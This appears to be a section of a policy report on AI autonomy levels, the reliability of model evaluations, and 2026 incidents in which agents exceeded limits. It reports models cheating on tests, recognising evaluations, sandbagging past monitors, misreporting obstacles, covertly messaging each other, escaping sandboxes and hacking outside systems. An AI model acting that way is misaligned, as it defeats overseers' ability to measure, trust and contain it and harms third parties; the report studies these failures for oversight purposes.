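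The levels of autonomy run from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, which is fully open autonomy. No robot can currently earn A5, because Eide and Holt don't think the available evidence could support it. A robot that physically assists people cannot go above A2, however good its record, and evidence from a care home does not count towards permission to work in a private house.

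In their main example, a care home wants a robot to deliver meals. The robot scores 720 for generalisation, its ability to cope with situations unlike those in its training, and the assessors want at least 750. It therefore starts at A2, which means that it works under supervision. To reach A3, where it would have conditional autonomy, it needs a better generalisation score and must also meet four conditions:

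- at least 400 supervised hours on this task at this site;
- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour;
- a score of at least 98% for following the set procedure when something goes wrong, which includes securing whatever it is holding, moving to a safe position and calling the responsible person;
- no unresolved incident as serious as a near miss or minor injury.

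Suppose the robot works for 500 hours and staff have to intervene once, a rate of 0.2 per 100 hours. It scores 99% for following the procedure, has no serious incidents, and gets 760 for generalisation when the assessors retest it. It moves up to A3, and staff no longer have to supervise each meal round.

Three months later, the home rearranges its dining room. The robot keeps getting stuck, and staff intervene twice in the next 200 hours, which is four times the limit of interventions per hour for promotion. If the home applies the same limit to keeping the authorisation, the robot's status changes to suspended and its level drops automatically from A3 to A2, so no manager has to decide to demote a robot that everyone has come to rely on. A near miss would also trigger suspension, while any harm to a vulnerable resident would end the authorisation and require a report.

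In this example, the robot and its permissions were the same before and after the failure, but the room had changed. The home found out because it was still measuring performance. The failure makes it hard to accept Eide and Holt's statement that capability is "invariant" across settings. Their generalisation score is useful because a robot that does well in one place may do badly in another.

The proposed thresholds are also less demanding than they look. The robot can need help at most once in 400 hours. But if interventions happen independently and at a constant rate, a robot that needs help four times as often as the limit allows would still meet that condition about 9% of the time. Rare harms are a bigger problem, because a robot that seriously injures someone once every 10,000 hours on average has a 96% chance of injuring no one seriously in the first 400. Barrett and colleagues warn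 that people may take a quiet period as proof that they never needed the safeguards, when they have only been lucky. A good record is therefore reasonable evidence about dropped trays but very weak evidence about catastrophes, so fixed ceilings matter more for catastrophes.

Eide and Holt describe their figures as informed proposals that nobody has validated. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and their company, Wybe Labs, developed two of the three layers. The first layer might also be too strict for current models to pass. Eide and Holt propose that a robot should get even provisional permission only if the model violates safety constraints in fewer than 15% of the relevant tests, but none of the leading models tested in 2025 got below 30% on a Google DeepMind benchmark they cite. Newer models may do better, and the proposal would use a different version of the benchmark.

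An office could adapt the scheme for its inbox assistant. The assistant might start by drafting replies, earn permission to send appointment confirmations by itself, and go back to drafting if it sent one to the wrong client. The office would do better to measure the assistant's experience in messages than in hours, because software can take more actions in an afternoon than a meal robot takes in months. The office would also need a rule for updates. Eide and Holt limit robots that learn on site to A3, since a robot may behave differently after a month of learning than it did when the assessors tested it. An office assistant can change more abruptly, because its developer may replace the model overnight, and the new model would have no record of its own.

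## How well capabilities and propensities can be measured

When a developer replaces the model behind an office assistant overnight, testing the new model is the quickest way to learn what has changed. In November 2025, Apollo Research considered rules based on such tests premature, mainly because researchers disagreed about what to test for. The tests' accuracy is a separate question, and we now have another year of results to help judge it.

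Whether capabilities and propensities can be measured well enough depends on what people want the results for. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high will still show which of two rooms is warmer, but a court could not fairly use it to decide whether an office was colder than the law allows. If the error varied from room to room, the thermometer might not even rank the rooms correctly. Tests of AI models raise the same questions of whether a score is accurate, whether it ranks models correctly, and whether it can be used to set a legal threshold.

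On the evidence so far, capability tests are often inaccurate but rank models fairly well when the differences between them are large. Propensity tests are less accurate and rank models less well. Neither kind of test yet produces a number that legislators could safely put into a statute, although companies have made major decisions using results they knew to be flawed.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of what AI agents can do, the 50% *time horizon*. This is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR gives the agent software tasks of many lengths and works out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. An agent that completes nine in ten of the ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and one in ten of the two-day tasks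 has a time horizon of two hours. As eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, this is not how long the agent can keep running. It might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

Around the time of the Playbook, time-horizon estimates were imprecise but usable. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range was less than a working day, and METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

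Seven months later, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different answers. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depends on what METR does with these attempts:

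| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tests' reliable range |

The interval in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

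A model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill. It might have been able to do the work honestly, though, and then a failure would understate its skill. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes but leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. A policymaker worried about loss of control might also not want to ignore the cheating, because the ability to get round a test's rules is itself worrying.

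The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit to it when asked, and often did not mention it in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR adds that the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats. Cheating is a propensity, so an evaluator has to know something about a model's propensities to measure its capabilities.

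Other choices affect the score too. The harness made a large difference to Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, and AISI has shown that raising an agent's compute limit changes both its measured capability and the apparent rate of progress across the field.

The results of AISI's hardest hacking test may understate or overstate the danger a model poses. The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company's well-defended computer network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra then succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a bigger budget or a human helper might improve them. But Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) also gives reasons why they might overstate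 the danger to a real company. The simulated network had no security staff to respond to an intrusion, AISI had turned off some of its defences for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. It is therefore unclear whether a safety margin should raise or lower the estimate of the danger.

### From test scores to harm in the world

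A policymaker could not tell from a test score, even a perfectly accurate one, how much harm a model could help someone do. Some of the best evidence on how the two differ comes from biology, where researchers have compared what people achieve with and without a model's help.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run in a Massachusetts laboratory between June and August 2025. The 153 participants had minimal laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Half could use the internet but no AI models, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the laboratory work involved in producing a virus.

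Access to the models made no significant difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The models may still have helped. The main comparison is between four people who completed the sequence in one group and five in the other, far fewer than Hong and colleagues had planned for (they assumed success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without). If access had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants with the models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from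 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a slight hindrance or a substantial benefit, but probably not with a fivefold benefit.

Results from tests on a computer are more alarming. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to models answered more than 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for those without, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The two studies used different tasks and people, and the figures are different kinds of ratio, so the difference between 4.16 and 1.4 is not a clean measure of how much the computer tests exaggerate. But it makes sense that the effect would be smaller in a laboratory, where a novice may not notice that a model's answer is wrong and some of the necessary skill is manual. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single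 AI model.

Some of the gap may close as people get better at using the models. About 40% of the participants with model access never uploaded an image, although a model could have examined a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and add that better models and specialised tools have appeared since.

OpenAI's High capability threshold for biology depends on whether a model would meaningfully help a novice, and a laboratory trial comes much closer to measuring that than exam questions do. Researchers could find out whether computer tests are accurate enough for policy by running larger trials with several models of different strengths and checking whether the models that score higher on the computer tests also help people more in the laboratory.

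Such trials are slow. This one took eight weeks, and the results came out six months later. During the trial, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model that the organisers had to add. By contrast, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological assessment that began on 26 October 2026, produced preliminary findings four days later and ended before the model's release on 17 November. An eight-week trial would not have fitted into that schedule. Developers will probably keep basing release decisions on quick tests, and slow trials can at best show how far to trust those tests.

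### When a model recognises the test

Propensity is harder to measure than capability, because the evaluator needs the model to behave as it would in ordinary use. A restaurant inspector whom the staff recognise learns how clean they can keep the kitchen rather than how clean they usually keep it. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, creates the same problem.

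In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. A simple calculation shows when this becomes serious. Suppose that a model misbehaves in a proportion *p* of real situations, that it recognises a proportion *r* of tests, and that it always behaves well when it recognises one. If it is no better at recognising the tests in which it would have misbehaved, then:

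measured rate of misbehaviour = *p* × (1 − *r*)

For a model whose true misbehavior rate is 10%, an increase in *r* from 2% to 20.6% lowers the measured rate from 9.8% to 7.9%. An evaluator could tolerate that error. But if *r* reaches 90%, the measured rate falls to 1%, which makes the model look ten times safer than it is.

Awareness can also reverse the order of two models:

| | Real rate of misbehaviour | Tests it recognises | Measured rate |
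|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 10% | 4.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 80% | 2% |

Model B misbehaves twice as much as Model A, but its measured score is less than half as high. An evaluator who knew *r* could correct for this, but evaluators can count only the cases in which there is some sign that the model recognised the test.

The problem has grown since the Playbook. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing between tests and real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before deployment. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) listed evaluation awareness among the limits of its findings on Astra's behaviour. Six days later, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. GPT-6.2 Astra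 showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

It is also getting harder to catch the problem by reading what a model writes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had more control over its chain of thought than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without its monitors detecting it. The testers asked for this behaviour, so the result does not show that Astra hides its abilities of its own accord. But it means a capability test could fail in the same way as a propensity test if a model had a reason to look weak.

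In its report on Sol, METR was, reasonably, somewhat reassured that it and OpenAI had seen the model cheat and conceal misbehaviour. If these tendencies showed so openly, OpenAI would probably notice worse ones too. A later model that appeared to behave much better might worry METR more, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release can't show whether a model with fewer observed failures is safer or just better at hiding them. Finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

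Apollo Research made a similar case in May 2026, arguing that evaluators need deeper "white-box" access, which would let them study a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They might then find the internal pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress that pattern, and see whether the model behaves worse. Apollo tests models and would benefit from this access, but METR came to much the same view from its own work.

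Rare failures would still be hard to measure even if no model could recognise a test. The refund shop needed to know whether *p* was above about one in 40,000 a day. To be 95% sure that a failure rate is below one in 40,000, a tester needs roughly 120,000 independent trials without a failure. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Even if a model had completed all of them without a failure, its true failure rate could still have been as high as one in 18,000.

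The best evidence that a propensity score is accurate would be that it matches the model's behaviour in ordinary use. A developer could publicly predict how often a new model will exceed its instructions, then have outsiders compare the prediction with what monitoring finds over the following months. OpenAI already monitors Astra for misalignment whenever outside customers use it with tools, so much of the necessary monitoring is in place. But the comparison would be informative only if monitoring caught most of the misbehaviour, and a model that can deceive testers may also be able to deceive monitors.

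### Whether tests put models in the right order

If tests reliably show which models are most dangerous, a regulator with limited staff can examine those first and may not need accurate scores.

Separate tests of the models' hacking ability seem to agree. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra and Sol in collaboration with OpenAI and reported the results in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. AISI tested them separately on Zero Energy. Both found Astra far more capable than Sol. But results conflict on whether models stay within the limits of their task.

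In AISI's simulated security tests, pre-release versions of Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had turned off the classifiers meant to block this kind of behaviour. Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5, an older model, never did. Astra still occasionally attacked outside targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits clearer.

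OpenAI's own tests put the two models in the opposite order. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. In the simulation based on coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

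| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: hacking challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| AISI: Zero Energy solved | Never | In every completed run |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |

Both organisations may have reported their results correctly. A model's tendency to exceed its instructions could depend on the kind of task. If so, there is no general answer to which model is better behaved, and each ranking holds only for situations like those in the test. Astra might also have recognised that it was being tested more often in one set of tests than in the other. AISI considers awareness of the simulation the main limitation of its results.

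Ability could explain part of the difference, because an attack counts as complete only if it succeeds. A model that attempted an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in 10.5% of those attempts would have a completion rate of 6.3%, the same as Sol's. Another that attempted one in 40% of runs and succeeded in 73% of those attempts would have a rate of 29.2%, the same as Astra's. The first model would have the worse propensity despite its lower completion rate. Ability probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since AISI says that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often in general, but its possible effect is a reason to report attempts and successes separately.

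Astra's behaviour was also hard to place on a single scale. It often asked for permission before attacking, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. In some cases it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission. A company whose staff answer such requests might prefer Astra, while one that leaves its agents unattended overnight might be safer with Sol.

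Capability rankings can also be unreliable when models are close. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol's time horizon was about the same as that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below that of Claude Mythos when cheating counted as failure. If cheating counted as success, Sol would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 and presumably Mythos.

Several evaluators who had no part in training the models could check propensity rankings by testing the same models on different tasks. If they mostly agreed on the order, and the lowest-ranked models later caused more incidents per task in ordinary use, a regulator could rely on the ranking without trusting any of the percentages. The results for Sol and Astra suggest that the field is not yet close to having such a ranking.

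### Decisions that companies made on imperfect tests

Poor measurements have nevertheless changed what companies do. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI gave up the release date because of a propensity test, even though it had competitors. *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, links the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra.

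This is the strongest evidence against a sweeping version of the Playbook's claim. OpenAI needed to know only that GPT-6.1 Astra would exceed its scope too often, not exactly how often.

A bad result is usually more informative than a good one, because a model that behaves well may only have recognised the test. If it misbehaves even though it may suspect a test, the developer learns something about its propensities. However, a model that thinks it is in a simulation might take risks it would avoid elsewhere. AISI can't rule this out for Astra, though it thinks, partly from earlier incidents, that Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. Even so, a failed test is a good reason to delay a release, and a much stronger reason than a passed test gives for going ahead.

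OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the report about GPT-6.1. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Since it also showed more evaluation awareness, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is "losing ground". That goes a little beyond the evidence, because the extra awareness may not have changed how the model behaved. But OpenAI cannot show that it didn't, so it has less reason to trust the new result than the old one.

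SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its external classifiers turned off, rarely refused one set of dangerous biological requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. SecureBio didn't need to estimate the probability of a biological attack to find the problem, and it could check the fix by running the same test again. But the update may have worked only on requests similar to those in the test.

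Although METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, it still judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based these judgements on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. Three estimates that differed by a factor of more than 20 were useless for describing Sol precisely, but METR thought the evidence as a whole was good enough to judge whether Sol had reached a distant threshold. METR also considers capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models, which is a reason to keep measuring it even when the measurements are poor.

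Some developers treat uncertainty about a model's capabilities as a reason to add safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August for a similar reason. This approach lets a company act early even if its tests are weak, but the laboratory trial suggests that it will also sometimes restrict models that would have given novices little help.

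### Whether a score can fix a legal threshold

A company can use its judgement to weigh conflicting results, but a law that imposes costly duties above a certain score has to give the same answer whoever applies it, even when a company's lawyers argue for a different one.

Suppose a legislature imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, or one working week. Sol would be exempt if the tester counted cheating as failure, but covered under either of the other rules. The statute could specify the scoring rule, but METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, lowers a model's time horizon when it cheats on tasks it could have completed honestly. A developer could therefore escape the extra duties because its model behaved badly. Counting cheating as success would avoid this, but the law would then cover some models that are merely good at exploiting buggy tests.

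Legal thresholds don't have to be very accurate. Legislators use training compute, a crude measure, because other people can check the calculation. A test score would need some of the same reliability. The tester would also have to be independent of the developer, which is difficult when the developer controls access to the model. METR evaluated Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. It says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust formal oversight.

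Tests also go out of date. A law written early in 2026 that required special safeguards for any model able to break into Zero Energy would have covered two OpenAI models before the end of the year, although legislators might reasonably have expected it to affect nobody until 2027. Once models could break in, the test could no longer distinguish those that barely managed it from those that could do far worse.

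The most persuasive evidence for a capability threshold would come from a trial run of the law. Several independent laboratories would test the same models from the same written instructions, while the developers did everything the rules allowed to lower their scores. If the laboratories still agreed closely enough to put each model on the same side of the threshold, a court could use the result. Legislators would also need evidence that harm becomes much more likely around the threshold, or they would be choosing the number for convenience, as they did with compute. A propensity threshold would have to pass the same trial, and the laboratories would also have to show that the models were not behaving well just because they recognised the test.

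In the meantime, a law can require tests without setting a pass mark. It could require developers to give outside evaluators deeper access, publish results that conflict with their own, and explain in writing why they released a model that had failed. The European Union also avoids a fixed score by defining high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Capability tests can often be used to rank models in this way. But a comparable rule for propensities would have required deciding whether Sol or Astra was better behaved, and AISI and OpenAI would have given opposite answers.

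## Whether deployment limits hold against capable systems

A cap on refunds limits the damage from both Sol and Astra, whichever is better behaved, as long as neither can get past it. The £25,000 figure for the refund shop depended on neither being able to.

### The refund limit when it can fail

Suppose the agent misbehaves, and let *q* be the probability that it then gets past the limit. As before, *M* is the most it can lose within the limit and *L* is the most it can lose with full access. If it always causes the largest loss it can:

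expected loss from a misbehaviour = (1 − *q*) × *M* + *q* × *L*

With *M* at £25,000, *L* at £4 million and *q* at 1%, the expected loss is £24,750 plus £40,000, or £64,750. Although the limit holds 99 times out of 100, this is more than two and a half times the expected loss under a perfect limit, and the worst case is again £4 million.

| Chance that the limit fails (*q*) | Expected loss from a misbehaviour | Reduction compared with full access |
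|---|---|---|
| 0 | £25,000 | 160 times |
| 0.1% | £28,975 | 138 times |
| 1% | £64,750 | 62 times |
| 10% | £422,500 | 9 times |
| 50% | £2,012,500 | 2 times |

The probability that the agent misbehaves cancelled out of the original calculation, but *q* doesn't. It depends on whether a misbehaving agent tries to exceed its limit, which reflects its propensities, and on whether it succeeds, which depends largely on its capabilities. The shop therefore has to consider both intrinsic factors, and its answer may be wrong for the next model.

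This weakens Apollo's case less than it might seem. The limit saves an average of (1 − *q*) × (*L* − *M*) each time the agent misbehaves. With a perfect limit that is £3,975,000, and with a *q* of 1% it is £3,935,250, only 1% less. A cheap limit would be worth having even if it failed half the time. The shop's uncertainty about *q* therefore hardly affects whether it should install the limit, but it matters much more to whether the agent is safe enough to use at all, because a shop that could survive losing £25,000 but not £4 million needs *q* to be very small.

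A limit is also more likely to fail as the number of agents grows. If 1,000 agents each have an independent one in 1,000 chance of getting past it, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. If they can tell each other what they have found, one success may be enough for all of them. A second barrier can reduce the risk. Two independent barriers that each fail 10% of the time will both fail only 1% of the time, but a model skilled enough to defeat one may well be able to defeat the other.

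### How limits failed in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 involved agents that acted outside the limits people had set, or thought they had set.

| Incident | Limit meant to apply | Stated or enforced? | Why it didn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face, July | No internet access and, in many runs, no contact between agents | Enforced | Agents overcame it |
| Anthropic's three breached organisations, from April | No internet access | Meant to be enforced, and the prompt described it as a fact | Misconfigured |
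| Australian Medicare portal, June | The portal's restrictions on its files | Enforced by the portal | An agent overcame it |
| AISI's cyber tests, July | None on using the internet against outsiders | Neither | Missing |
| OpenAI research model, September | No internet access | Enforced | Misconfigured |

The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of capable agents overcoming an enforced limit. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking ability inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. It had tested the sandbox beforehand, but agents in training runs had started leaving messages for one another by 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. In early July, OpenAI repaired part of the isolation and restarted its tests. The agents had internet access again by 8 July and were running commands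 on Hugging Face's servers three days later. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out.

The agents' task seems to have affected *q* too. Of the test's 898 problems, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on their improvised message board during the attack. The agents most responsible also used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning. An agent with an easier task or a smaller reasoning budget might never have tested its limits. A deployer can control both, although neither is on Apollo's list of affordances and permissions.

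OpenAI had also run these tests without its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning and without the safeguards it applies for customers. It later found that using the ordinary ChatGPT software and system prompt could reduce the models' propensity to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This claim deserves some caution, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to make the monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour.

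Anthropic's incidents required much less skill. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the prompt told Claude the test had no internet access. The test did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which ran the test environment. Claude then used basic techniques to break into the real systems of three organisations. The prompt's claim about internet access probably made things worse, because Claude believed the systems it found were part of the exercise. No one had told Claude where it was allowed to look, either.

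The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but concluded that it was still in a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped, although later than Anthropic would have liked. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, but they suggest that *q* need not rise with every improvement in ability, because a more capable model may be less likely to try to pass a limit even though it is more likely to succeed if it tries.

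Such failures are also easy to miss. Anthropic found the three incidents, which took place in six test runs, by reviewing 141,006 runs. Someone reading 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had not noticed anything.

In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was doing a seemingly harmless task, researching public spending on medicine. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent bypassed restrictions on a Medicare statistics portal and gained unauthorised access to files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", according to Information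 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the agency running the portal might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not emailed it, which OpenAI did only in September.

An organisation that reviewed this deployment under the DAP framework would probably not have called it high-stakes. It might have given the agent a web browser, forbidden it to log in anywhere, and assumed that private files would stay private. But an agent with a browser can test the security of any website. The deployer does not control that security, and the people who do may not know that the agent exists. For broad affordances such as a browser, *q* therefore depends partly on the least secure site the agent can reach, which is another reason to allow a short list of sites and block the rest.

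The agents in AISI's *Incident Report* had no comparable barrier to overcome, because AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers to find out the most the models could do. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge, using seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs.

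AISI did enforce one limit, a sandbox that separated the agents from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. This is mildly encouraging, but the agents had less reason to attack the sandbox because they already had internet access. AISI also found that some prompts wrongly suggested the challenge had no legitimate solution. That doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, since they sometimes went beyond the task even when they had what they needed to solve it legitimately.

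### An experiment on lost instructions

These incidents can't separate the effect of a limit from the effects of the model and the task, because several things went wrong at once in most of them. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, varied three conditions independently in a simulated workplace. The researchers, from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, gave agents ordinary jobs that they could finish without breaking any rule. Then they changed:

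- *goal pressure*, by adding something like an urgent deadline;
- *lost information about limits*, by replacing the agent's history with a summary that left out what it was forbidden to do;
- *unsafe opportunity*, by making an unauthorised action technically possible.

The summary mimics a common practice. When an agent on a long job produces more text than the model can take in at once, the software around it condenses the earlier part. A summary such as "restore the service by going back to the previous version" may keep the goal but omit the instruction to wait for a manager's approval.

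Ying and colleagues tested every combination of the three conditions with five models and six kinds of work, running each case five times, for 1,200 runs in all. They counted a run as loss of control if the agent took an unauthorised action that had an effect. This threshold is much lower than Apollo's, under which most of these failures would count only as Deviation.

| | No unauthorised action possible | Unauthorised action possible |
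|---|---|---|
| Agent still has its instructions about limits | 0% | 9.33% |
| Agent has lost them | 0% | 55% |

Losing the instructions raised the rate by almost 46 percentage points when an unauthorised action was possible. Pressure had a much smaller effect, raising the overall rate by 3.2 points. In the worst combination, it raised the rate from 49.3% to 60.7%, though one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

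Ying and colleagues then tried ten other kinds of work in which agents were under high pressure, had lost instructions and could take an unauthorised action. Agents broke the rules in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for the best model to 92% for the worst. In the customer refunds job, the agent transferred money without authority in 48% of runs. When the researchers repeated all ten jobs with the instructions intact, agents broke no rules in 250 runs. In a further test on four of the jobs, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary left out the limits and in none when it kept them.

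The experiment gives a good reason not to rely on stated limits alone. An inbox assistant told never to delete messages may obey at first, then delete some after its software summarises the conversation and drops that instruction. Even with the instructions intact, agents in the first study broke the rules in 28 of 300 runs when they had the opportunity. The later result of zero is better, but it came from different jobs and doesn't invalidate the earlier one.

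The zeros in the left-hand column are much less informative. Ying and colleagues defined a violation as an unauthorised action with an effect, and no such action was possible in those runs, so the rate had to be zero. In the terms of the refund example, they set *q* to zero. The experiment shows what happens without an enforced limit, but it can't show how often a capable agent would defeat such a limit. It also doesn't show how often real software drops instructions, because the researchers removed them on purpose.

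### Two ways to read the evidence

People who distrust deployment limits can fairly cite the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI knew it was testing hacking skills, had built the isolation for that purpose, and repaired it after the first problems, but the agents still overcame it. A bank or power company deploying a similar model would usually know less about it than OpenAI does. On this reading, a limit is only a temporary obstacle, and intrinsic factors determine what happens once a model is capable enough.

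Apollo's supporters can reply that the outcome depended on deployment limits each time. AISI's agents could act against strangers because the internet was open, and Anthropic's could because somebody had left open a connection that should have been closed. Neither needed exceptional ability to get past barriers. Even at Hugging Face, monitoring might have stopped the attack in time. The experiment by Ying and colleagues also supports this reply, since the same models' violation rate fell from 62% to zero when they could still see their instructions.

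The reply is persuasive for limits that were missing or misconfigured. An organisation can check whether a connection is closed without knowing anything about a model's capabilities, and Apollo's checklist would prompt it to do so. But the reply is weaker if every breach is taken as proof that the limit should have been stronger, because then no incident could count against relying on limits. In the Hugging Face case, the reply implies that OpenAI needed a barrier strong enough for those particular models, but OpenAI would have had to know how capable they were to build one.

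According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that the breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That seems right. Better isolation could have contained the agents, but it would not have been necessary if they had given up on impossible tasks.

The sample also limits what either side can conclude. Incidents come to light when limits fail, and nobody publishes records of when they hold. All five incidents involved agents that developers or evaluators were running themselves, often without the safeguards that customers get, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how well limits would hold for an office assistant. The incidents do strengthen the case for the Playbook's thinly supported decision to treat AI research and development as high-stakes, since the Hugging Face attack began in that setting.

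### What the developers changed

Most of the immediate responses were extrinsic. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious transcripts. AISI now requires a reason for granting internet access. It is also adding finer controls on that access, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a test. In its incident report, AISI says that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused use of its most advanced models in research clusters for runs that could execute code. It has since separated risky work more strictly and restricted internet access.

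OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to agents' activity on government websites. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) instead attributes it to a research model gaining limited internet access through a configuration error.

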